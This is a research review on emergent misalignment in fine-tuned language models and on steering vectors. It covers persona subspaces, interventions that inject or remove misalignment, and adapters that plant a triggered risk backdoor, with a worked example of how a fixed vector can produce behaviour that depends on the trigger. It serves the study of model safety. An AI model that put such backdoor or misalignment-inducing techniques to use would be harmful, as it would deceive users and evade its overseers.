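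Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that narrow and broad misalignment also emerge at different times, with models mastering the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the broad misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. Zhang and colleagues usually saw misalignment rise as training loss fell, which is compatible with this finding because a task score can level off while the loss keeps falling. But Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, so the pattern may not be general.

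Mixing in other data can also separate the general solution from the narrow one. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) recommends interleaving safety examples whose perplexity differs widely between an aligned and a misaligned model. This reduced emergent misalignment while still allowing the model to learn narrowly misaligned tasks. The general solution therefore seems to be a strong default of ordinary training, but not the only way a model can learn to give bad advice.

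### A persona subspace in the untouched model

The 2025 direction came from models that were already misaligned. Nadaf, an independent researcher, looked for a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation.
2. Nadaf runs the same answer through the model again behind a system prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless, and once more behind one that describes the writer as careful.
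3. Subtracting the average residual stream over the answer in the careful run from that in the reckless run gives a difference vector.
4. The four leading singular vectors of many such differences give a four-dimensional subspace for each domain.

The answer is identical in both runs, token for token, so the difference reflects the system prompt's description of the writer. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, using 12 questions per domain and 24 of the model's 48 layers.

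Nadaf measured the overlap between two four-dimensional subspaces as the average squared cosine of their four principal angles. The value is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averages 4/5,120, or 0.00078, for random subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional stream. The four domains had an average overlap of 0.513, 657 times the chance level.

Nadaf reports angles of about 45°, so the overlap of about one half comes from all four directions being partly shared, rather than two being fully shared and two not at all. The domains therefore have a good deal in common but are far from identical.

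The ratio of 657 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same procedure also gives overlaps hundreds of times above chance for contrasts unrelated to recklessness. When Nadaf repeated it with system prompts that varied writing style or topic, the overlap between domains was 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic. A more useful test is whether the shared persona subspace is just the style subspace. The overlap between those two was 0.182, and the persona subspace's overlap with the topic subspace was 0.097. Recklessness seems to have its own representation in the model, with some style mixed in.

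None of this shows that the model acts on the representation. For that, Nadaf had to intervene.

### Removing and injecting the subspace

For the interventions, Nadaf used a version of the subspace with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. If the columns of Q are the directions at a layer and h is the residual stream there, the replacement

h ← h − QQᵀh

removes the part of the stream that lies in the subspace. Nadaf applied this throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice, at every token. The operation also blocks gradients that would pass back through those directions. Nadaf then switched it off before testing, so the results show what the weights learned without the subspace, and not what the model does when part of its stream is missing.

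The opposite intervention adds the leading direction to the original model's stream, without fine-tuning. The strength is a fraction of the stream's typical length at each layer. The figures below come from the same evaluation, and the last column gives the share of training-domain questions that the model answered in the harmful way it had learned.

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned | Without it | Narrow behaviour, with and without |
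|---|---|---|---|
| Project out of activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 0% and 90% |
| Project out of activations after training | 17.7% | 27.9% | Not reported |
| Project out of weight gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% | 82% and 80% |
| Keep only this part of weight gradients | 11.5% | 26.7% | 51% and 80% |
| Inject into the original model | 45.4% | 0% with a random vector | Not applicable |

Projecting out a random subspace of the same size during training left misalignment at 27.5%. This control rules out that removing any few directions would have the same effect as removing the persona subspace. But Nadaf acknowledges that the two subspaces do not contain the same share of the residual stream. The model may barely use four random directions out of 5,120, so removing them is a weak test. A fairer control would remove other directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace.

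The subspace also overlaps with a direction associated with the model's ordinary assistant behaviour (average cosine 0.565), so Nadaf worried that the projection might work by disturbing that behaviour. When Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the training, misalignment was still 0.0%.

The injection results depend heavily on strength. Misalignment was 0.3% at a strength of 0.15, 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30. At 0.30, 98% of the answers were still coherent, but at 0.50, fewer than 5% were. Only a narrow range of strengths causes misalignment without making the model incoherent, but within that range, injecting a single direction at each of three layers can make an otherwise unmodified model more misaligned than fine-tuning does.

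Projecting out the subspace after training removed only about a third of the misalignment. Either a trained model can express misalignment without using the subspace, or projecting at three layers is too weak to remove the subspace's effect.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* also found incomplete effects with a single direction in other Qwen2.5 models. Projecting out a model's own persona direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%. Steering away from the direction while training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, but steering with random vectors did not raise it. Nadaf points out that projection sets the amount of the direction to zero, whereas steering subtracts a fixed amount and can make it negative, which gives training something to compensate for. The paper describes the persona as structured and partly shared between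 fine-tunes, rather than as one universal axis.

### Looking for the same concept in the weights

Nadaf's gradient experiment suggests that looking for the direction that represents misalignment in the activations can fail to find misalignment in the weights, even though a weight update adds to the residual stream. A filter prevented the matrices that write to the stream from changing along the persona subspace, and broad misalignment was the same as without the filter.

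This could happen if an adapter writes a direction b, perpendicular to the persona direction p, and a later, frozen layer responds to b by writing p. Removing p from the adapter's output would then change nothing, because the adapter never wrote it, but removing p from the residual stream during training would have an effect, because it would cut the connection between b and the later behaviour.

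As Nadaf recounts, the 2025 convergence paper compared a rank-one adapter's write vector with the misalignment direction in the residual stream and found a cosine of 0.04, somewhat above chance but still tiny. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's update reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Yet by layer 40, the downstream changes produced by the write vector and the misalignment direction had a cosine of 0.42. Someone who compared the write vector with a library of known directions would probably have concluded that the adapter had nothing to do with misalignment.

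Nadaf also tried to edit misalignment out of the weights after training, in three ways:

- The attempt to separate a standing disposition to misbehave from the ability to depict a bad character did not work. The ability fell at least as much as the disposition.
- Subtracting the persona component from finished updates did not reduce misalignment. That component made up only 0.3% of the update by size.
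- Removing the subspace from the columns of the writing matrices did not make the model harder to misalign. Injection took effect at the same strength as before, and when Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the directions that the edit had supposedly cleared.

It may still be possible to find misalignment in the weights despite these failures, because all three edits targeted the same place, applying the activation subspace directly to the writing matrices. Nadaf measured the edits by the probabilities of fixed answers and didn't judge any new answers. The weight-gradient runs also trained two kinds of matrix, while the activation runs trained seven, so comparing them doesn't isolate the difference between using activations and using weights.

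Another experiment, by Nadaf, started from the weights instead. It identified directions shared by the weight updates of three published misaligned models and prevented a new fine-tune from writing to them. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.541 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace. The reduction is small, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance with prompts as the unit of analysis. The intervention also damaged the model's ability to write as a bad character when asked. Still, the result suggests that someone looking for a concept in the weights should start with the updates and trace their effects forward, because the concept may appear in a direction that the update never writes to.

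### Entanglement or a blunt intervention

The projection that prevented broad misalignment also removed the narrow behaviour that the model was supposed to learn, so a model trained on reckless financial advice no longer gave any. Before the experiment, Nadaf had set a limit of 5 percentage points on the loss of narrow behaviour, but the actual loss was 90 points.

One explanation is that bad financial advice and broad misalignment are entangled, because both need the persona subspace. Another is that the projection was not selective enough, and left the model unable to represent any bad character. Harmless fine-tuning kept all of its narrow behaviour under the same projection, but this does not establish that the damage was specific to misaligned tasks, because Nadaf measured narrow behaviour with the same alignment score as broad misalignment. Any intervention that makes all answers well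 aligned will therefore give 0% for the harmful task and 100% for the harmless one. The model did stop giving bad financial advice, but we cannot determine why from this score.

A fairer test needs a narrow skill that the alignment score does not measure. Writing insecure code comes closer, and this skill can be separated from broad misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Nadaf) reports that projecting out a persona direction throughout low-rank training on insecure code reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while the model kept the coding skill. Projecting out a random direction reduced misalignment only to 4.4%.

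The choice of directions matters as well. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) also projects directions out during training. According to Nadaf, removing the leading components of the activation change without first interpreting them eliminated misalignment but destroyed performance on the intended task, as Nadaf's own projection did. Choosing directions by their meaning reduced misalignment and preserved performance on the task.

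Insecure code is easier to separate from general misalignment than bad advice is, because a model can write a vulnerable function without adopting an openly reckless character. But the narrow solution of Soligo et al. suggests that narrow harm can also exist without the general kind. We therefore think a blunt intervention explains the collapse better than an unbreakable link between the behaviours does. The two are still entangled with respect to this subspace, because nobody has changed one without the other by acting on it. When Nadaf kept only the part of the weight gradients that lay in the subspace, both behaviours fell.

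Nadaf's study is also limited by having one author and testing only one model. That model had already been through alignment training, so the subspace may come from that training instead of from pre-training.

The link to insecure code is also weak. In the original experiments, insecure code caused much less misalignment when it was presented as teaching material. Nadaf's judged answers do not show this difference, since the models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational controls 4.5 to 8.0%. The first training update did differ, raising the preference for misaligned answers about 7% more for insecure code than for the educational version. But an update on ordinary chat data pointed more closely towards misaligned answers than either the insecure-code update or a random direction did. The persona subspace includes the code domain, but this is little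 evidence that training on insecure code uses that subspace.

### Directions that do not transfer

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the convergence claim on more varied training data. The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice. Li and colleagues rewrote the medical questions as requests to complete code, and did the same with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They then extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model using the 2025 paper's method.

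| Base model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

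The high similarity between dangerous medical advice and odd musical taste is surprising. A direction they share might mean something like giving answers that most people would disapprove of, but it can't simply mean "harm". It might also partly reflect the conversational format, since the similarity disappeared when Li and colleagues put the same aesthetic preferences into code.

Ablating the insecure-code direction in the Olmo model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, while ablating the model's own direction reduced it to 1.30%. The insecure-code direction failed to transfer to this model, but the comparison includes no random direction, so we don't know how much of the rise was specific to insecure code.

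The cosines may also be misleading, because subtracting average activations captures every difference between misaligned and aligned answers. A model trained on insecure code sometimes answers ordinary questions with code, and if those answers are more often misaligned, the extracted direction will partly represent code. Nadaf's method avoids this by keeping the answers identical, and it found an overlap between code and the other domains. The two findings are compatible if the original model has a shared representation of reckless writers that only some fine-tunes use.

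The training method seems to affect whether a fine-tune uses the misalignment persona direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* measured the cosine between this direction and the change in activations caused by training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The cosine was 0.17 for a rank-one adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning on the same data, and full fine-tuning produced almost no broad misalignment. A direction that explains a rank-one update may therefore be irrelevant to a larger update trained on the same examples.

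Li and colleagues also found that misalignment is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. They measured this resemblance using the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. Models instructed by a system prompt to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to an evil persona. The pattern could still come from a single write direction, because an adapter with one read vector and one write vector would produce it if the read vector responded most strongly to questions like those in the training set.

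### Where the advice models agree

Experiments on attention heads, as well as cosines, suggest that models trained on different advice datasets share machinery. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the medical, financial and sports data with rank-32 adapters. To find which attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) push the stream towards each model's misalignment direction, they copied each head's output from the misaligned model into the original one and measured how far the stream moved. The same three heads ranked among the top five of 368 in all three models.

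They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model while it generated answers.

| Training data | Misaligned before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect on the medical model was much smaller. Over half of its misalignment remained, perhaps because it comes through other parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. On fixed answers, the replacements restored between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on average. These tests used only nine prompts, and the answers that defined the directions all came from the medical model. The results support a common mechanism for three kinds of bad advice in one small model,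 where Li and colleagues would also expect to find one.

### Different kinds of misalignment

In a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared a wider range of behaviours using fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two of the models count as misaligned but behaved quite differently. One, trained on helpful but profane answers, became verbally aggressive and sometimes selfish, but still mostly gave useful information. The other, trained on malicious data, gave openly harmful answers, which readers described as cartoonishly evil.

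Grouping them by geometry gives a different division. Hunter's steering vectors for profanity and malicious data overlapped somewhat, with a cosine similarity of 0.412. The malicious and medical vectors had a similarity of −0.081, even though both came from harmful data, and the profanity and medical vectors had a similarity of −0.235. Hunter grouped the profanity and malicious vectors and found that their average was at an angle of 100.2° to the average of two medical vectors. The financial and sports vectors formed another group, with a similarity of 0.746.

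Hunter concludes that misalignment has several independent mechanisms, but the draft's introduction describes a dominant shared component that explains 60 to 80% of the similarity structure. Differences in training procedure could account for part of the separation between vectors, because Hunter trained the profanity and malicious models while other groups trained the advice models. Hunter also took each vector from the layer where it worked best. That layer varied slightly between models, which could lower the similarities further. However, two groups trained medical models separately and their vectors had a similarity of 0.853, so training in different laboratories doesn't by itself make vectors perpendicular.

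The steering results are evidence against full independence. Hunter's vectors were 57 to 64% effective on the advice models, while the advice vectors were only 12 to 15% effective on Hunter's models. Perpendicular directions can influence the same behaviour if later layers combine them, so an angle of 90° is weak evidence that two mechanisms are separate.

Models trained on harmless data provide a clearer case of separate directions. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that is appropriate in its original setting but harmful in another. For example, selecting animals by sex is normal in farming, but a model that has learned to do so may recommend selecting job applicants by sex. The rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model.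 On the standard eight questions, the rate for the same models stayed at or below 2%.

Bakman and colleagues did this for gender equality, privacy and physical safety, and extracted a misalignment direction for each, which were nearly perpendicular to one another. This makes sense, since each model had learned a specific habit and had no examples of bad intent to generalise from. These are narrow solutions that training found without a KL penalty. An auditor who looked only for the general misalignment direction would probably miss them, and so would the usual evaluation.

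The mix of behaviours varies even among broadly misaligned models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters for eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They expressed each change as a share of the possible increase, where 1 is the worst possible rate. Pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the standard eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, whereas retesting the same fine-tune on different samples of questions gave a difference of about 0.07.

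Many of these pairs involve different base models, which could respond differently to the same direction. Comparing datasets averaged over the same eight models is more informative. If every dataset moved a model along the same line, and moving further always increased every behaviour, any two measures of misalignment should rank the datasets in much the same order. Domingues and colleagues found that 21% of dataset pairs changed order between the standard questions and their own average. For instance, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the standard questions but showed a clear increase in discrimination.

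This counts against the simplest single-direction account, but it doesn't establish how many directions there are. The reverse-shell vector produced different behaviour at different strengths, so moving along one line doesn't necessarily increase every behaviour together. A cleaner test would use rank-one adapters on a single base model, scale their write vectors until the overall misalignment rates matched, and compare the behaviours one by one.

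## Adapters that teach risk preferences, hidden cities and functions

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on data that implied a preference for risk, the identity of a city or the rule behind an arithmetic function. It is easier to check whether a direction has captured one of these concepts than whether it has captured misalignment, because nobody agrees on how many kinds of misalignment there are. The low-rank adapters often did little more than add one vector, yet that was enough for the model to answer questions quite unlike its training data.

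### Out-of-context reasoning

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, none of which appears in the model's context. For example, a model might immediately say who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, presumably by combining two facts internally. Evans notes that other definitions exist.

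The experiments here concern an inductive version, which *Connecting the Dots* (2024) defines formally. The training documents depend on a hidden fact z, but no single document states it. The test questions also depend on z but look different from the training documents. A model can do well on them only if it has learned z. In one task, the hidden fact is that "City 50337" is Paris. The documents give distances between City 50337 and known cities, such as 16,900 km to Sydney, and the test asks which country it is in or what people eat there. GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline on such questions.

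GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city task when the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. They conclude that a fine-tuned model probably learns the city's identity during training rather than working it out afterwards from memorised distances. If so, something in the weight update should represent Paris.

Wang and colleagues took two tasks from that work and two from a study of models that describe their own behaviour.

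| Task | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Choices between a gamble and a safer option, always answered the same way | Does the model describe itself as risk-taking or cautious? |
| Risk backdoor | The same choices, risky when a trigger is present and safe otherwise | Does the model report having a backdoor? |
| Locations | Distances and compass directions between a codenamed city and known ones | What is the city really called, and what is true of it? |
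| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random six-letter name | What does the function do, in words or in code? |

An earlier write-up of the risk experiments, *interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, describes the risk data as 288 multiple-choice questions. In one, the model chooses between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. The training data never labels an option as risky.

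### Forty nearly parallel vectors

Wang and colleagues used rank-64 adapters on the MLPs, either in every layer or only on the down-projection of a single layer. On the risk task, one adapter at around layer 22 did as well as adapters in every layer. On the function and city tasks, a single-layer adapter did better, because the models with adapters in every layer almost completely failed the test questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models overfitted. The best single layer for the function 3x + 2 was layer 2. For Tokyo it was layer 15, but the results were modest and only layers 14 to 16 gave any real generalisation.

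They then compared the vectors that each single-layer adapter adds at different tokens. They used the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet, and computed the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs of vectors. For the three tasks without a backdoor, the absolute similarity was almost always close to 1.

This is informative because the adapters had rank 64. Such an adapter can write anywhere in a 64-dimensional space, where two random vectors have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.1. Each adapter could have written in many directions, but on these tokens it used one. A rank-one adapter would pass the same test whatever it had learned, even if it was trained on random labels, because all its outputs are multiples of the write vector, so any two nonzero outputs have an absolute cosine of exactly 1.

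Parallel outputs don't prove that the update is close to rank one. The inputs to a down-projection may share a large component at every token, and the adapter's response to that component could dominate its output. Its other directions might matter on inputs that the two passages don't cover. Forty tokens is also a small sample. Later studies have measured the shared part of an adapter's effect over many more models.

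Taking absolute values also hides the sign. If an adapter added 3v on questions about gambles and −3v on naval history, every absolute cosine would be 1, even though the adapter would push the model in opposite directions on the two kinds of text. Cosines also ignore length, so an adapter that added 0.1v at one token and 10v at another would look just as constant. The outputs of a constant steering vector should lie along the same line, with the same sign and roughly the same length, but the test only checks whether they lie along the same line.

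We know the sign for one adapter, a rank-4 adapter at layer 22 trained to make safe choices. *interim research report mechanisms of awareness* gives its signed cosines on about 90 tokens of a Wikipedia passage on poetry. They were all close to 1, except those involving the first token. There is no comparable signed result for cities or functions.

### Extracting the vector and training it directly

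Better evidence comes from discarding the adapter and adding a fixed vector in its place. Let d₁, …, d₂₀ be the vectors that an adapter adds at the last 20 tokens of a passage. Wang and colleagues used two methods to get a unit direction u from them:

- **First principal component.** Take u to be the direction along which the 20 vectors vary most.
- **Unitise and average.** Rescale each vector to length 1, average the results and take u to be the direction of the average, so that tokens with unusually large outputs don't dominate.

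Both methods set the strength to the average projection of the adapter's output onto u, so the steering vector is

s = [(1/20) Σ (dᵢ · u)] u

A principal component u can point either way along its line. Multiplying it by the projection fixes the sign, because reversing u also reverses the projection and leaves the product unchanged. A constant vector can't capture how an adapter's effect varies across tokens. If the adapter adds 3u, u and −2u at three tokens, the extracted vector is about 0.67u, and steering adds it even where the adapter subtracted 2u.

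On the function 3x + 2, extracted vectors matched the adapters in early layers but varied more between runs and generalised less well overall. A constant vector therefore reproduces much, but not all, of what the adapter does.

Wang and colleagues also trained vectors from scratch. They froze the model, added a random vector of length 1 to the MLP's output at one layer, and adjusted the vector by gradient descent. These vectors did as well as the adapters or better on the risk, city and function tasks.

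For the risk task, they added the vector at the last token before the answer. For cities and functions, they added it only at the tokens of the codename, so the intervention is less general than the word "constant" implies. If the vector makes later layers treat the tokens of "City 12345" as Tokyo, the model can use what it already knows about Tokyo, which would explain why it can answer questions about the city's food. Wang and colleagues similarly hypothesize that, in all the tasks, the original model already represents the concept, many of its circuits use that representation, and training finds a vector that activates it.

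### The same experiments at rank one

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the risk task with a true rank-one adapter on one down-projection. In a second task, they trained a model on insecure code and asked it how secure its code was. In a third, they trained a model to play a game in which it has to manipulate someone into saying a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", and then asked it about the word. The figures give the share of answers that correctly reported the trained behaviour.

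| Intervention | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| One rank-one adapter | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| First principal component as a fixed vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-one adapter can only add multiples of its write vector, so replacing it with a fixed vector should test only whether the read vector's token-by-token variation matters. That variation doesn't seem to matter for self-reports about risk. But the principal component may not be the write vector here. The write vector for risk had a cosine of 0.02 with the write vector for insecure code and −0.27 with the principal component for insecure code. If the component came from the outputs of that same rank-one adapter, the two cosines should be equal apart from sign,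 so it is unclear what the component represents.

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness has no universal direction. Most cosines between risk vectors and code vectors were near zero, and vectors from one task produced correct self-reports on the other only 10 to 22% of the time. After they projected the code directions out of the risk vectors, at least 92% of the self-reports were still correct. This test adds little, because removing a direction whose cosine with a vector is 0.02 leaves more than 99.9% of the vector's squared length.

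A simpler reading is that these vectors are about risk or code, and the self-reports follow from that. In the earlier Gemma experiments, removing the word "you" from the ten self-report questions changed little. Adding the extracted safety vector at different depths affected self-reports and ordinary choices at roughly the same layers. Many of the self-report questions call for a one-word answer, such as "risk" or "safety", and a vector that makes words for caution more likely could produce the right answer without any self-knowledge. Describing 3x + 2 in code is harder to explain that way, so we find the function task a more convincing example of out-of-context reasoning, although it is less obviously about self-awareness.

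### Which vectors can be read

The risk task gave the most readable directions. *interim research report mechanisms of awareness* lists words for caution and reduction among the tokens the extracted safety vector favours, and "thrilling", "exhilarating" and "glam" among those at the opposite end. Together, the lists support reading the direction as an axis from caution to thrills, which is more specific than either would support alone. Between layers 20 and 29, the share of readable tokens fell roughly in line with the adapters' performance.

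The top tokens for the Tokyo vector were "teger", "URI", "engender" and fragments of words in several scripts. Its highest score was 0.072, and the safety vector's in the same paper was only 0.08. If we treat these scores as cosine similarities, a random direction in Gemma's residual stream would have a best match of roughly 0.07 among the model's 262,000 or so tokens. So the shared meaning of so many of the safety vector's top tokens across unrelated languages, rather than their scores, is the evidence that the vector means caution.

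Directly trained vectors were harder to read than extracted ones. In the earlier experiments, the top ten tokens for a trained safety vector included one word for reduction, alongside entries such as "titleImageUrl" and "JDBC". Yet this vector made the model choose safe options on held-out questions more reliably than the adapter did. Its cosine similarity with the extracted vector was about 0.5, so only about a quarter of its squared length lay along the extracted vector's more readable direction.

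### Can a concept have many write vectors?

A simple way to construct the vector for a city or function is to subtract the model's activation on the codename from its average activation on the real name, such as "London" or "divide_by_four". Adding this naive vector at the codename should make the model treat the codename as the real name, and it works well in early layers. But the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with the naive ones. A function's learned vector was no closer to its own naive vector than to those of other functions. Learned vectors for the same function also differed considerably between random seeds.

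One explanation is that every run finds the same useful component and adds something inert to it. Write the vector from run i as c + nᵢ, where c is the shared component and the nᵢ are perpendicular to c and to one another, each k times as long as c. The cosine between two runs is then

1 / (1 + k²)

If the inert part of each vector is twice as long as the useful part, the cosine between runs is only 0.2, even when the useful parts are identical. Wang and colleagues started each vector in a random direction and used no weight decay, which would have shrunk the parts that training didn't need. Some of the variation across seeds could therefore come from the starting vectors. How much depends on how much the vectors grew during training, and subtracting each starting vector before taking the cosines would be an easy way to check.

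This can't be the full explanation, because if c were the naive vector, each learned vector should at least be closest to its own naive vector. The naive and learned vectors seem to be different directions that both make the model treat a codename as a known function.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this is to be expected. For a small push v, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the effect unchanged. But J is different for every prompt, so a component that has no effect on one question may have an effect on another. The argument also holds only approximately when the push is large.

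Their experiments are less persuasive than the argument. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness, and saw negligible changes, but we would expect a short random vector to do very little anyway. They also found two sentiment vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects on the model's answers. Since these vectors partly oppose each other, neither may have changed the sentiment much.

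Work on refusal gives firmer evidence. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made refusal vectors by three methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, yet the later connections that carried one vector's effect also carried most of the effect of the others. Different write vectors can apparently act through the same later connections, much as the write vector of the rank-one misalignment adapter came to resemble the misalignment direction only in later layers.

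A vector can also work without resembling anything the model does naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were respectively 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activations when the model does the task unaided, and vectors of that typical length did almost nothing. The vectors for hidden functions may be different, since the naive vector for those is a natural difference in activations and works in early layers.

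So a concept can probably have many write vectors, at least if we count any vector that produces the expected answers. Two adapters with perpendicular write vectors may have learned the same concept, and an auditor who compares only the cosine similarity of their write vectors would miss this.

### Conditional behaviour from an unconditional vector

Wang and colleagues propose that their fixed backdoor vector can depend on the trigger because it changes the queries in later attention layers. An attention head at the last token computes a query q, compares it with a key kⱼ for each earlier token j, and gives that token the score

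sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the query. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the average of the tokens' value vectors under those weights.

Suppose the steering vector changes the query by r. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, show that each score then rises by (r · kⱼ)/√d. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights alone, so only differences between keys matter, and the ratio of the weights on tokens j and m is multiplied by

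exp(r · (kⱼ − kₘ) / √d)

*DISCO* (2025) proves a similar result. Although r is fixed, its effect depends on which keys are in the prompt. The keys and values of the trigger's tokens don't change, because the trigger comes earlier in the text and later tokens can't affect earlier ones in this kind of model.

As a made-up example, suppose the last token attends equally to ten tokens, one of which is the trigger, and the steering vector raises the trigger's attention score by 4 and leaves the others unchanged. The attention weight on the trigger rises from 10% to e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 86%. Suppose also that the trigger's value vector pushes the model towards risk by 3 times its attention weight, and that the steering vector directly pushes the model towards safety by 1. With the trigger, the total is 3 × 0.86 − 1, or about 1.6 towards risk. Without the trigger, the same steering vector gives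 a total of 1 towards safety.

The backdoor failed when Wang and colleagues restored the original queries. With those queries restored, the later MLPs could still combine the steering vector with trigger information that already reaches the last token, so this mechanism alone is unlikely to explain the backdoor. The experiment does not show which tokens the altered queries attend to, or whether the trigger's value vectors point towards risk.

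Steering doesn't always depend on attention in this way. When Cheng and colleagues froze every attention weight at its unsteered value, refusal steering lost only 8.83% of its effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that a vector trained to improve reasoning left attention patterns largely intact when added at the second-last layer. Neither vector had to make the model do opposite things depending on a trigger, so a change in queries may matter mainly for that kind of task.

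The backdoor task is still poor evidence about out-of-context reasoning, because the model never showed any. The adapters and the trained vectors were both nearly perfect on new prompts like those in training, but the models did worse than the original Gemma when asked whether they had a backdoor. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites the work as showing that these effects degrade when a trigger hides the behaviour. That may be true, but the earlier write-up suggests that Gemma may be too small for such self-reports, or that the original success with a larger model was luck. Since the adapters failed along with the vectors, the task can't show whether some kinds of out-of-context reasoning need more than a vector.

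It also leaves open whether the backdoor adapters behave like constant vectors, because Wang and colleagues left this task out of their cosine test. The success on new prompts may depend on training the model to be actively safe without the trigger as well as risky with it. In the earlier experiments, accuracy on held-out questions was much worse when the model was trained to be risky with the trigger and to behave like the original model without it. A typical backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged, as do the sparse adapters other researchers have trained. This experiment gives little reason to think that one fixed vector can do that.

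## How much of an adapter's effect is the same for every input

Wang and colleagues trained single-layer adapters that added nearly parallel or antiparallel vectors at 40 tokens, but their test ignored the vectors' sign and length. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured how much of an adapter's output stays the same across prompts and how much of the trained behaviour depends on that constant part.

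They trained rank-8 adapters on every linear projection in every layer of 18 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Each model got a separate adapter for each of 26 benchmarks. Seventeen of these are tasks with right answers, such as sorting news articles by topic or answering medical exam questions. The other nine are behaviours:

- four traits (answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic, or in bullet points);
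- three transformations (copying the input, returning its last word, or echoing it when a condition holds);
- two arbitrary mappings (a letter cipher and a 26-entry lookup table), which a model can learn only from the fine-tuning data.

### The constant component and the remainder

Let ΔW be the update to one weight matrix and z the input to that matrix at the last token of a prompt. The adapter adds ΔWz to the matrix's output. Let μ be the average of z over held-out prompts. Because ΔW is linear,

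ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first term, the constant component, is the same for every prompt. The second, the input-specific remainder, averages to zero because z − μ does. This is the only way to split the adapter's effect into a constant and a part that averages to zero.

Gröger and colleagues compare the two parts by their energy, meaning their average squared length. Writing E for the average over prompts and expanding the square gives

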